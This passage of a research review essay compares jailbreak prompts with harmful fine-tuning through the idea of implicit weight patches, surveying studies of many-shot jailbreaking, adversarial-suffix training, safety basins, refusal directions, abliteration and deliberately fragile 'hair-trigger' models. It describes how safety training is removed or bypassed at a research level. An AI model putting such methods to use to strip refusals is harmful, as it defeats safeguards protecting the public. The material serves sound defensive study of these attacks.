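| How long the change lasts | One conversation | Until somebody replaces the weights |
| Cost of another harmful request | Often a new prompt and several attempts | Almost nothing |
| Safeguards outside the model | Filters, rate limits, account bans | None that the attacker can't remove from a private copy |

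The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and that developers of closed models have more control over how their models are used. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an open release reaches skilled and unskilled actors at the same time and can't be restricted to some of them. According to *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), filters are still useful in a deployed service but can't stop someone from changing the weights.

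The order of moves can differ too. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a model before the victim downloads it and never sees the victim's queries or the model's answers. This attacker has to choose in advance one weight change that works for whatever the victim asks. A jailbreaker can read each refusal and try again, in effect choosing new weight changes for each request. Someone who fine-tunes a model for private use can edit the weights directly and also revise them after seeing the model's answers.

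The neighborhood statement describes only the model, so it leaves out any defenses around it. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that internal activations clearly separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts in eight models, so a company could use those activations to screen requests. If a model complies with 20% of jailbreaks and a filter blocks 95% of those, only 1% of jailbreaks get through, but a safe radius would still reflect the 20%.

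The single threat model may also replace an easier problem with a harder one. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites Rando and colleagues for the view that defending against fine-tuning is strictly harder than defending against jailbreaks. A company that keeps its weights private may not need to solve the harder problem, except to protect against theft of the weights or misuse of a fine-tuning service.

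An advocate can reply that a shared mathematical object need not imply shared defenses. Structural engineers use the same equations of motion for wind and earthquakes but protect buildings against each differently. A developer could likewise use patches to analyze prompts while relying on filters for prompts and access controls for weights. This is a fair defense of the mathematics, but it gives up much of the framing's practical promise that one radius could measure both risks and one training method could reduce them.

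### Do the attacks look alike inside the model?

A shared defense against prompt attacks and weight changes would be more plausible if both disrupted the same internal steps. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found large differences even between two kinds of fine-tuning. The study fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of harmful compliance and, separately, on ten examples that gave the model a new identity. Each attack raised the model's average harmfulness from about 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

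The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's activations. In the original model the probes worked well from about layer 14 onward. After training on harmful examples, their accuracy dropped sharply beyond layer 19, while after the identity attack it hardly changed. Training on harmful examples also lowered the scores of typical refusal words by 7.0 on average, compared with 3.9 for the identity attack. But the identity attack did more damage to the model's ability to finish a refusal it had started. Leong and colleagues concluded that different attacks need different defenses. They studied only one model, which is now old, and didn't compare fine-tuning with prompts. Still, if two fine-tuning attacks differ this much, a jailbreak can't resemble "fine-tuning" in general.

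Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found similar variety in newer models. They compared supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and abliteration, which edits the weights to suppress a direction associated with refusal. All three made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B almost maximally harmful. They then told the altered models to reflect on safety before answering. This cut the harmfulness score of the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible, but lowered the score of the Qwen model trained with supervised fine-tuning only from 4.8 to 4.1.

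Kabir and Tiganj take this as a general difference between the two attacks, but their Llama results don't support that. Llama's scores fell about equally, from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning. The evidence that the attacks damage other abilities differently is more consistent. Supervised fine-tuning cut Llama's score on an easy science test from 73.9% to 42.4%, while reinforcement learning cut it only to 69.7%.

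Jailbreak prompts also differ from one another in what they suppress. *HARC* (2026) tracks two directions in a model's activations, one for recognizing harm and one for refusing. A well-known persona prompt suppressed refusal but left the recognition of harm intact. An automated method that rewrites requests did nearly the reverse, and an attack that disguises requests as code suppressed both.

The most relevant studies compare prompt attacks with weight attacks and find them partly similar. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without removing the model's internal representation of the request as harmful. Fine-tuning a model to comply also left that representation largely unchanged. This is compatible with the results of Leong and colleagues, whose probes still worked in the middle layers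 after both attacks. Zhao and colleagues used the representation to build a detector. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. However, an attacker who fine-tunes a private copy of the model can leave the detector out.

The pruning experiments of Orgad and colleagues give the strongest evidence of a common cause. Removing one small set of weights reduced harmful answers under eight jailbreaks, including one that writes the start of the answer and one that disables refusal by editing the weights. Different jailbreaks therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights to produce harmful answers. But fine-tuning the pruned model on a few harmful examples largely restored such answers. Removing these weights also did not prevent emergent misalignment, which depended on a different set.

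One reason to expect such differences is that models generalize differently from prompts and from training. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and their colleagues (2025) gave models the same information in prompts and through finetuning. Overall, the models could use it more flexibly when it was in the prompt.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the clearest example of a defense that doesn't carry over from activations to weight updates. The paper identifies a small set of activation directions that were associated with misaligned personas before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, but removing them from the gradients that update the weights left it at 26.6%. A plausible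 explanation is that training can still reach those directions indirectly, by changing what feeds into weights that already write to them. So a developer who finds the direction in which a prompt pushes a model's activations can't assume that blocking that direction in weight updates will protect against fine-tuning.

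## Does a longer attack prompt mean a larger weight change?

The single threat model needs a limit on how far any realistic prompt can move the weights, and long prompts are the obvious worry. If every added example pushed the implicit weight patch further, an attacker with a long enough context window could move the weights outside any neighborhood. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of compliance, is a natural test because researchers have measured how its strength depends on the number of examples.

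### A power law in the number of examples

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, studied the attack mainly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. They put up to 205 examples before harmful requests from four categories, including deception and discrimination, and recorded how often the model complied.

| Examples | Compliance, lowest to highest category |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0% to 1% |
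| 32 | 4% to 18% |
| 128 | 29% to 64% |
| 205 | 39% to 73% |

Compliance had not leveled off even with the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On an easier test, yes-or-no questions about psychopathic traits, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the harmful answer almost every time after about 128 examples. All five models are old, and Che and colleagues could not get the attack to work on Llama 3 in their setup.

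A success rate reveals little when it is close to zero, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to a particular harmful answer. Averaged over requests, it followed

−E[log P(harmful answer given n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K.

The left side measures resistance. C sets its starting level, α sets how fast it falls as examples are added, and K is its lower bound. If K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with slope −α and an intercept set by C.

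Take C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 as an illustration. With one example the resistance is 8, which corresponds to a probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%. Every fourfold increase in n then halves the resistance:

| Examples | Resistance | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

An evaluator who stopped at four examples might dismiss the attack, but the same line predicts a probability of 61% at 256 examples. The formula averages logarithms, so these probabilities are geometric means, and the ordinary average could be higher. The formula doesn't work for a prompt with no examples, because n^(−α) is infinite when n is zero. Anil and colleagues got a better fit for short prompts by replacing n with 1 + n/n_c, where n_c is another fitted constant.

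The same kind of curve appeared on six harmless benchmarks, including trivia and common-sense questions. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it may be hard to block without making the model worse at learning from legitimate examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer examples.

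### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues measured how ordinary safety training, both supervised and by reinforcement learning, changed the curve. Training raised the intercept, which made a harmful answer less likely when the prompt had few examples or none, but it did not reduce the exponent. (One figure caption reports a fall in the intercept, but the text and another caption report a rise, and only a rise fits the lower probability of harm.) They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to 10 examples followed by harmless answers, and tested them on prompts with up to 30 examples. The intercept rose again and the exponent stayed about the same. K did not change much in any of these experiments.

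With K at zero, an attacker who wants to bring resistance down to a level L needs

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

examples. In the illustration above, reaching L = 1 takes 64 examples. Doubling C raises this to 256, and halving α raises it to 4,096. Raising K to 3 puts L = 1 out of reach, because the probability can then never exceed e^(−3), or 5%.

A higher intercept therefore only increases the number of examples the attack needs. That may be enough if the context window is short, but context windows are getting longer, and Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with another jailbreak could reduce the number.

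This is a problem for any fixed radius. If patches keep growing as examples are added, the radius covers prompts only up to some length. If patches stay within the radius at every length, the radius also contains the patches of prompts that make the model comply nearly every time, so the model is not safe everywhere within it. Safety training that moves only the intercept does not solve this problem, but a floor K well above zero would.

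Results from one of the simplest defenses suggest that an attack prompt's length is a poor guide to its effect. When Anil and colleagues added a short warning before and after the attack text, the success rate of a 205-example prompt fell from 61% to 2%. They left for later work the question of how much such warnings interfere with legitimate use.

### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but got a more encouraging result from training. (Panickssery is also an author of the 2024 study.) They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of ordinary conversations, simple number-sequence tasks and attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. They then ran attacks with up to 48 examples, drawn from three sets of harmful requests and one set designed to make the model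 insult its user. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers:

| Attack | Appropriate answers before | Appropriate answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 96% |
| Insults | 4% | 100% |

GPT-4, the second judge, gave figures within three points of the first judge's. Removing the markers that separate user from assistant in the attack text also helped. Even without fine-tuning, this raised the share of appropriate answers to at least 99% on the three harmful sets, but only to 27% to 46% on insults.

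Unlike Anil and colleagues, Ackerman and Panickssery found that training changed the slope. On three of the four sets, the fine-tuned model's resistance no longer fell with more examples. On the first set, it still fell, but more slowly, and they estimated that jailbreaks would begin to work at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens, four times the length of their longest prompts.

The fine-tuned model could still learn from legitimate examples. It did as well as the original model on a task that it could solve only by inferring a rule from the prompt. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark, not significantly different from the original's 7.85. The main drawback was in long ordinary conversations, where Claude rated the original model's replies better 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's better 22% of the time.

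Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the flatter slope to their training data, which included attacks written for systems that strip out the usual markers. The slope may also be flatter because they tested only lengths within the range the model had seen. They trained on attacks with between 8 and 65 examples and tested with at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as those in their targeted training. So I would not treat the flat curves as evidence about much longer prompts, though Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that training on longer attacks might fix any weakness there.

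### Short training attacks against long test attacks

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) conclude that protecting a model against an attack of length M requires training it on attacks of length proportional to only √M.

The theory uses a one-layer model with linear attention, which does linear regression from N examples in its prompt. An attacker appends M more examples and may shift each input by a distance of at most ε. This threat model bounds the change to each input, but the number of examples can vary.

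The square root arises in two steps:

- Training on attacks of length M_train makes the model respond less strongly to its context. When the attack is strong and much shorter than the rest of the prompt, the response shrinks roughly as 1/M_train².
- A test attack of length M_test then adds a squared error proportional to the squared response times M_test².

The product is M_test²/M_train⁴, or (√M_test/M_train)⁴, so doubling the length of the training attacks offsets a fourfold increase in the length of the test attack.

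The theorem describes how error grows with attack length but doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate. Its bound is never below four times the error of a model that ignores the prompt and always predicts zero. A defense that worked only by making the model ignore its context would be useless, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. When the attack used the same method as training, its success correlated with √M_test/M_train, the square root of the attack suffix length divided by the training suffix length. The correlation was above 0.7 on every model. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced attack success by at least 30% in all experiments, even against 120-token suffixes. This training took 12 to 14 hours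 per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

Results for other suffix attacks were mixed. Training almost completely stopped two of them, so their success rates varied little and a correlation would be hard to detect. Two others showed a clear correlation on some models but not all, and one of these showed none on Llama-3-8B. Training with longer suffixes doesn't seem to add protection against attacks of a different kind. Against a method that rewrites the whole request, training with 20-token suffixes cut the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 84% to 42%, but training with 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%.

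The correlations also don't show that the square root is needed. The plain ratio M_test/M_train would rise and fall with attack success too, since it grows with longer attacks and shrinks with longer training.

Both these results and those of Anil and colleagues show that training weakens an attack of a given length and that attackers can regain some of the loss by adding length, even though the two studies appear to conflict. Anil and colleagues' targeted training used up to 10 examples, and their test prompts had up to 30. The ratio √30/10 is 0.55, the same as √120/20 in Fu and colleagues' study, although one counts examples and the other tokens. Fu and colleagues did not test many-shot jailbreaking, whose prompts can be hundreds of times longer than their suffixes.

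### A cap that does not depend on length

These studies measure behavior, so they don't show how large the corresponding weight changes are. However, the architecture limits the size of one part of the patch.

Most current models normalize a token's vector before it enters the feed-forward network, which gives every vector about the same length. Let z be the normalized vector without the context and z_C the one with it. The patch to W then has norm

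‖ΔW‖ = ‖W(z_C − z)‖ / ‖z‖.

W stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, σ. Two vectors of equal length differ by at most twice that length, which happens when they point in opposite directions. So

‖ΔW‖ ≤ 2σ,

whether the context has ten tokens or a million. Less extreme changes have lower caps. If the context turns the vector by 60 degrees the cap is σ, and if it turns it by 90 degrees the cap is 1.41σ.

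For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent random entries with standard deviation s has a Frobenius norm of about 4,096s and a spectral norm of about 128s. The cap is twice the spectral norm, or 256s, which is about 6% of the Frobenius norm. If the patched matrices in every layer were like this, the combined norm of the patches would also be at most about 6% of the combined norm of the matrices, because squared Frobenius norms add across layers for both.

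The 6% is a rough estimate for an idealized matrix. Nobody has measured it in a real model, and two features of real models can raise it:

- After normalization, a model multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so the vectors no longer have exactly equal lengths. If the scales range from 0.5 to 2, one vector can be four times as long as another, and the cap rises from 2σ to 5σ, or about 16% in this example.
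- Training can leave a matrix with a few directions that it stretches much more than the rest. If σ is 10% of the Frobenius norm, the cap is 20%.

Even a 6% change can drastically alter the output for a particular input. A patch at the cap has twice the spectral norm of W. When z_C is exactly opposite to z, the patched matrix maps z to −Wz instead of Wz. The patch can do this with a small Frobenius norm because it has rank one.

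### The part without a cap

The residual connection needs a second patch, and normalization doesn't limit its size. In Llama, the patch's norm is ‖v_C − v‖/‖y‖, where v_C and v are the vectors before normalization and y is the input to the network's last matrix. If v_C − v has length 30, the norm is 3 when y has length 10 and 60 when y has length 0.5. Gemma's version has no upper limit either.

Goldwaser and colleagues point out that the architecture puts no limit on ‖v_C − v‖, since larger weights earlier in the model can make it arbitrarily large. In a model with fixed weights, ‖v_C − v‖ has a limit however long the prompt is, because attention averages over the context, but that limit could be far above 2σ.

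The available measurements come from ordinary prompts, not jailbreaks. Goldwaser and colleagues describe their patches for Gemma 3 as "generally sparse and low-magnitude". For comparison, the original parameters had a norm of around 10,000. The numerically stable version of the update gave much smaller changes than the direct formula. The measurements don't show how the patch norms grow with prompt length, because they cover only a handful of short prompts and are summarized over all generated tokens.

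### Smaller steps, and what they leave open

Dherin and colleagues varied the number of examples in a small transformer trained on linear regression. They computed the patch after each new example and measured its distance from the previous patch. The distances shrank smoothly toward zero. When they replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads the examples one at a time into a single running state, the distances never converged.

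Averaging limits the total change. The nth example moves the average only 1/n of the way from its current value to that example, so the average can't leave the range of the examples. Shrinking steps alone don't guarantee a limit. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 7.5 after 1,000 examples, and if they all pointed the same way, they would eventually pass any radius.

Anil and colleagues use the same idea in a toy model of their attack. One attention head averages a vector from each example, and that average is the only information about the examples that reaches the rest of the network. As the number of examples n grows, the average approaches a fixed vector, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks as 1/n. They offer this as one possible source of the power law and have not tested it in real models.

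In a small extension of the toy model, an attack can keep improving after its patch has almost stopped growing. Suppose the rest of the prompt receives as much attention as eight examples, so that n examples together receive a share n/(n + 8) of the attention. In the simplest block, without normalization, the patch norm is then the same share of its eventual maximum. Suppose also that the log-odds of compliance rise linearly with the share, from −10 at a share of zero to 2 at a share of one.

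| Examples | Patch norm, share of maximum | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 2% |
| 32 | 80% | 40% |
| 152 | 95% | 80% |

When the attack grows from 32 to 152 examples, compliance doubles while the patch grows by less than a fifth. A harmless prompt with 152 translation examples would take the same share of attention, and its patch could easily be larger than the attack's. Under these assumptions, no limit on patch size separates safe prompts from unsafe ones.

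If the rest of the prompt instead held as much attention as 800 examples, the patch would be about four times as large at 152 examples as at 32, and its size would track the attack fairly well. The cap rules out unlimited growth in the patch to W, but we can't tell from the cap whether real attacks come near it.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure patch norms and attack success together as examples are added, although the tools to do so exist. A researcher could take a model that is vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, keep the harmful requests fixed, and compute the patches that absorb only the examples, for each token of the answer and each number of examples. The study would have to report the norms for the input matrices and the residual path separately, since only the input-matrix norms have a cap. It would also need a control with equally long prompts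 full of harmless examples, because otherwise a rising norm might reflect only length.

If the patch's norm rose along with compliance and stayed low for the harmless prompts, a radius would be a sensible measure of danger. If attack and harmless prompts gave patches with similar norms, the danger would have to depend on the patch's direction. I expect something closer to the second result because harmless tasks follow the same power law, though the shared power law is only weak evidence about norms.

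The same measurement on Ackerman and Panickssery's model, before and after fine-tuning, could also show how their defense works. Smaller patches after fine-tuning would suggest that it reduced the harmful examples' influence. If the patches stayed the same size but no longer led to compliance, that would suggest fine-tuning made those weight changes harmless.

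## Which weight changes break safety, and do prompts make them?

Two weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on safety. Researchers study this by moving a model's weights along a line in small steps and checking after each step whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The resulting curve is called a safety landscape, and its shape depends heavily on the direction of the line.

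### Random directions

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) first described safety basins in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They changed the weights of four open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B) along random directions. They scaled each direction layer by layer, so that a step of 0.1 changed every layer by 10% of its Frobenius norm. After each step, they sent the model 80 harmful requests and checked its answers for standard refusal phrases.

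All four models kept refusing throughout a region around their original weights, then stopped almost immediately outside it. But general ability in these tests peaked at the original weights and declined gradually away from them.

Peng and colleagues compared models by averaging the refusal rate over steps from −0.5 to 0.5, leaving out altered models that no longer refused anything. They chose this range because changes of more than half the weights' norm broke the models completely. Llama 2 scored 85 out of 100. The score measures a basin's depth rather than its width, so it doesn't give a safe radius.

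The score depended on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Removing the default system prompt from an earlier version of Mistral 7B lowered its score from 74 to 21. A basin therefore depends on both the weights and the prompt, so a safe radius measured under one system prompt may not hold under another.

The last experiment used jailbreak prompts that earlier researchers had developed against Llama 2 and Vicuna. Small random changes to the weights often made these prompts fail, though the Llama 2 result comes from only six prompts, four of which worked on the unaltered model. Under the single threat model, a successful jailbreak moves the model out of its basin and a small random change often moves it back, so these prompts may only just reach unsafe weights. But an attacker could look for prompts that work on many altered copies at once, as Peng and colleagues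 point out.

### Worst-case and fine-tuned directions

Chen and colleagues later mapped Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for safety. Larger models had wider basins, while the performance of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters declined smoothly.

For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave refusals intact when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in every weight. A claim like this needs only 44 tests if every sampled direction is safe, because if 10% of directions were unsafe, the chance of drawing 44 safe ones in a row would be 0.9^44, just under 1%.

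They then searched for the worst-case direction, keeping the change the same length as the random ones. Performance collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, on every model and benchmark.

Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, computed how each differed from the original, and rescaled the differences to the length of the random changes:

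| Fine-tuning | Data | Refusals along this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The developer's own further training | Wide basin, much like a random direction |
| Ordinary | General instructions from the Alpaca dataset | Narrower basin with steeper sides |
| Adversarial | Harmful examples, for 10 steps | Rapid collapse, with other abilities intact |

Qi and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 follow the same order. One pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca raised its rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%, while fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised it from 1.8% to 88.8%.

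The adversarial case is the most worrying for security, even though the worst-case curve is steeper, because a model that has lost all its abilities is useless to an attacker. According to Chen and colleagues, the safety basins of Llama and Qwen are about as wide as their basins for general ability, so a random change large enough to remove a model's refusals would ruin its general abilities too. Peng and colleagues, however, report that their models still wrote fluently after refusals had gone. The distance that matters to a defender is the size of the smallest change that removes refusals and leaves the model capable, which neither the random nor the worst-case curve measures.

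### Why almost every direction can be safe

The difference between random and worst-case directions comes from the number of weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 7 billion weights has a total length of about 0.01 × √7,000,000,000, or roughly 840. But because the noise is spread over 7 billion directions, it typically moves the model only about 0.01 along any one direction chosen in advance.

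Suppose a model stops refusing once its weights move more than 0.03 in one particular direction, and no other direction matters. That threshold is three standard deviations of the noise, which exceeds it about once in 740 draws. So more than 99.8% of random changes of length 840 are safe, yet a change 28,000 times shorter removes the model's refusals if it points in that direction.

Surviving random noise is some evidence that there aren't many bad directions, but almost none about whether there are a few. With 1,000 independent directions like this one, a random change would cross at least one of the thresholds about 74% of the time.

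Harmful fine-tuning can find those few because it follows the gradient. In this example, a prompt would be harmless with patches of length 840 if they were like random noise, but dangerous with patches of length 0.03 if they followed the gradient. We therefore can't tell these prompts apart using a bound on patch size, such as the cap that normalization puts on part of the patch.

### Models that fail after one training step

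Two models that answer every prompt identically can have different landscapes. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a network can avoid every forbidden answer before a single training step on one harmless example and give one afterward. No black-box test, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can distinguish this network from one that stays safe after the same step.

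A network with two weights and output w₂w₁x shows how this can happen. It computes the same function with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so suppose a training step subtracts 0.01 times the other weight from each. The first pair becomes 0.99 and 0.99, and the product falls from 1 to about 0.98. The second pair becomes 9.999 and 0, and the product falls to 0. The proof does the same with matrices, chosen so that the step produces a particular forbidden answer.

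Bakman and colleagues then trained special versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to have this weakness. In these experiments the single step used 32 harmless examples, not one. The table gives the share of safe answers to a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary version | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Llama, specially trained | 95.4% | 8.5% |
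| Mistral, ordinary version | 85.2% | 80.9% |
| Mistral, specially trained | 94.8% | 4.4% |

The failure also occurred with new examples from the same dataset, but a step on math problems had little effect. The ordinary versions stayed broadly safe. Bakman and colleagues leave open whether normal training ever produces such fragile models.

The result is therefore a warning about deliberately sabotaged models more than about typical ones. It also shows that establishing a safe radius requires changing or inspecting the weights. Testing a model's answers isn't enough, however many prompts the tests include.

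### Is there a safety direction?

If harmful changes shared a recognizable direction, a defender could block changes in that direction and still allow useful training in others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this in *AsFT*. They subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterward and call the difference the alignment direction. The weights of Llama 2, Qwen 2 and Gemma 2 could move 13 to 67 times as far along this direction as along a harmful fine-tuning direction before safety broke down. *AsFT* describes the safe region as a "narrow safety basin", long in one direction and thin in others.

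The AsFT defense penalizes movement at right angles to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. In a test on Llama 2 with a mixture of math problems and harmful examples, 56.0% of answers were unsafe after standard fine-tuning, compared with 14.4% with AsFT. Math accuracy was 23.8% with standard fine-tuning and 26.0% with AsFT.

The defense works in these tests, but the geometric explanation is less convincing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that harmful updates have a cosine of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and infer that harmful updates are unusually orthogonal to it. But in a space this large, nearly any update, useful or harmful, is almost entirely orthogonal to any single direction. Even a random direction with a cosine of 0.0085 has more than 99.99% of its squared length orthogonal to the alignment direction.

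The penalty may therefore work largely by keeping updates small. Lisa, a competing defense that limits how far the weights drift by other means, reduced unsafe answers almost as much, to 16.0%, but its accuracy was only 19.4%. This suggests that the choice of direction may matter more for preserving useful learning than for preventing harm.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They took the strongest directions of the alignment update and kept only the part of later fine-tuning updates that lay along them. This part had a stronger effect than a part of equal size along random directions, but it increased mathematical ability after math training and harmfulness after harmful training. Any training seems to have a large effect along these directions.

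They also fine-tuned models on data that was one-fifth harmful and then deleted the part of the update along these directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. The main directions of the harmful updates overlapped more with those of the useful updates than with those of the alignment update. A filter that blocks harmful updates by direction would therefore block much useful learning too.

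Some of the harmful training was weak. It raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's harmfulness score only from 1.55 to 2.09 on a five-point scale, so differences between directions would be hard to detect.

AsFT's success is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety has no separate subspace. AsFT applies its penalty during training, so the optimizer may find another way to learn the task. Ponkshe and colleagues delete part of a finished update, which removes whatever the model had learned there.

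A single attack can still do its damage in very few directions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) examines the weight changes left by harmful fine-tuning on small datasets, using singular value decomposition to split each change into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Removing the two largest pieces restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100% on four models, while removing two random pieces never brought them above 26%. The random pieces were also smaller, so size may explain part of the difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, two ordinary changes to the training setup made this repair less effective.

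Different attacks also change models in different ways. Kabir and Tiganj found that models trained by reinforcement learning to comply with harmful requests still classified those requests as policy violations, and their internal representations stayed close to the original in the early layers. Models fine-tuned on harmful answers largely stopped classifying the requests this way, and their representations changed throughout. A defender who blocks the directions used by one attack therefore has little reason to expect protection against the other, and even less against prompts.

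### What a rank-one change can do

Prompt patches have rank one in each matrix, but Evans and Tanner's theory of minimal weight perturbations suggests that they can still do much damage. The smallest weight change that shifts a layer's output by b for a single input a is b aᵀ / ‖a‖², which is also the formula for an implicit weight patch. The smallest single-layer attack on one token and the patch for a prompt therefore differ only in b, which is whatever change leads to the attacker's chosen output in the attack and the correction that the context makes in the patch.

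Evans and Tanner checked their formula on a five-layer classifier by training one layer at a time to flip a label. With only a weak penalty on the size of the change, training succeeded in every layer but moved the weights 1.3 to 3.9 times as far as the theoretical minimum. When they allowed changes in several layers at once, the total change needed was smaller. So an evaluator who measures how far a fine-tuning attack moved the weights may overestimate how far it had to move them.

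A weight change has to be larger if it must affect some inputs and not others. Suppose an attacker wants to change the output for one input but not for another, and the two input vectors have a cosine of 0.99. The change can then act only on the part of the first vector that is perpendicular to the second, so its norm must be about seven times as large as it would be without this restriction. A weight attack that removes refusals and preserves everything else must satisfy many such constraints. A prompt's patch has none because it needs to work for only one token.

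Rank-one changes can also strengthen refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, average a model's activations on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and take the difference as a safety direction s. They then modify every matrix W that writes to the residual connection:

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s has length 1, w̄ is the average of W's rows, and α sets the strength of the change. The change can be tiny. If W has 4,096 rows of independent random entries and α = 1, the change's Frobenius norm is typically about 1/4,096 of W's.

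On Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 90.7% to 36.7% and of another from 40.3% to 11.7%. A general knowledge score barely changed, and the model still answered 99% of harmless requests. The smallest Qwen model became less helpful, with compliance on harmless requests falling from 98.6% to 91.4%.

This is good evidence that changing the weights in a chosen direction can protect against prompt attacks, but not that the prompts had pushed in the opposite direction. A weight change that lowers the log-odds of compliance by 5 will cancel a jailbreak that raises them by 5, even if the two work through unrelated mechanisms.

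The edit also has limits as a way to restore safety. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes writing a base model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned version that has become less safe. But *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that restoring the refusal direction in activations did little to repair Llama 3.1 8B after harmful fine-tuning, so some of the damage must lie outside that direction.

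### Do jailbreak prompts point the same way?

No published study appears to have compared the implicit patches of jailbreak prompts with the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning in a language model. The evidence so far comes from activations. For example, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts markedly lower the cosine similarity between a model's activations and its refusal direction. One would expect this of any prompt that stops a model from refusing.

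Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the question most directly in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They argue that many-shot jailbreaking is in effect fine-tuning on harmful data, done through the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they tracked the activations for a fixed harmful request as they increased the number of harmful examples before it from 1 to 16. The activations moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of benign ones.

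They explain this drift with two equations. The first, the patch formula, holds for any context. The second describes how activations would move if the examples caused a gradient step on harmful data. But it assumes this step, so it can't show that the examples cause it. Their measurements show that activations drift, but not that the corresponding patches align with fine-tuning.

The direction of the drift may even be evidence against their account. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to comply left its internal representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. If many-shot prompts instead make the model represent harmful requests as benign, they work differently from fine-tuning. This is uncertain because the measured axis separates harmful from benign prompts, so it may also reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

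Chen, Zhang and colleagues also based a defense on their theory. It adds one example of a refusal after the user's request, and they report that this substantially reduces the success of several long-context attacks. They describe the example as moving the request's activations back toward safety. But in a model that processes text from left to right, later text can't change the activations of earlier tokens, so the example must work through the tokens that come after it. The defense is useful in practice, but its success is weak evidence for the theory.

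### How to test it

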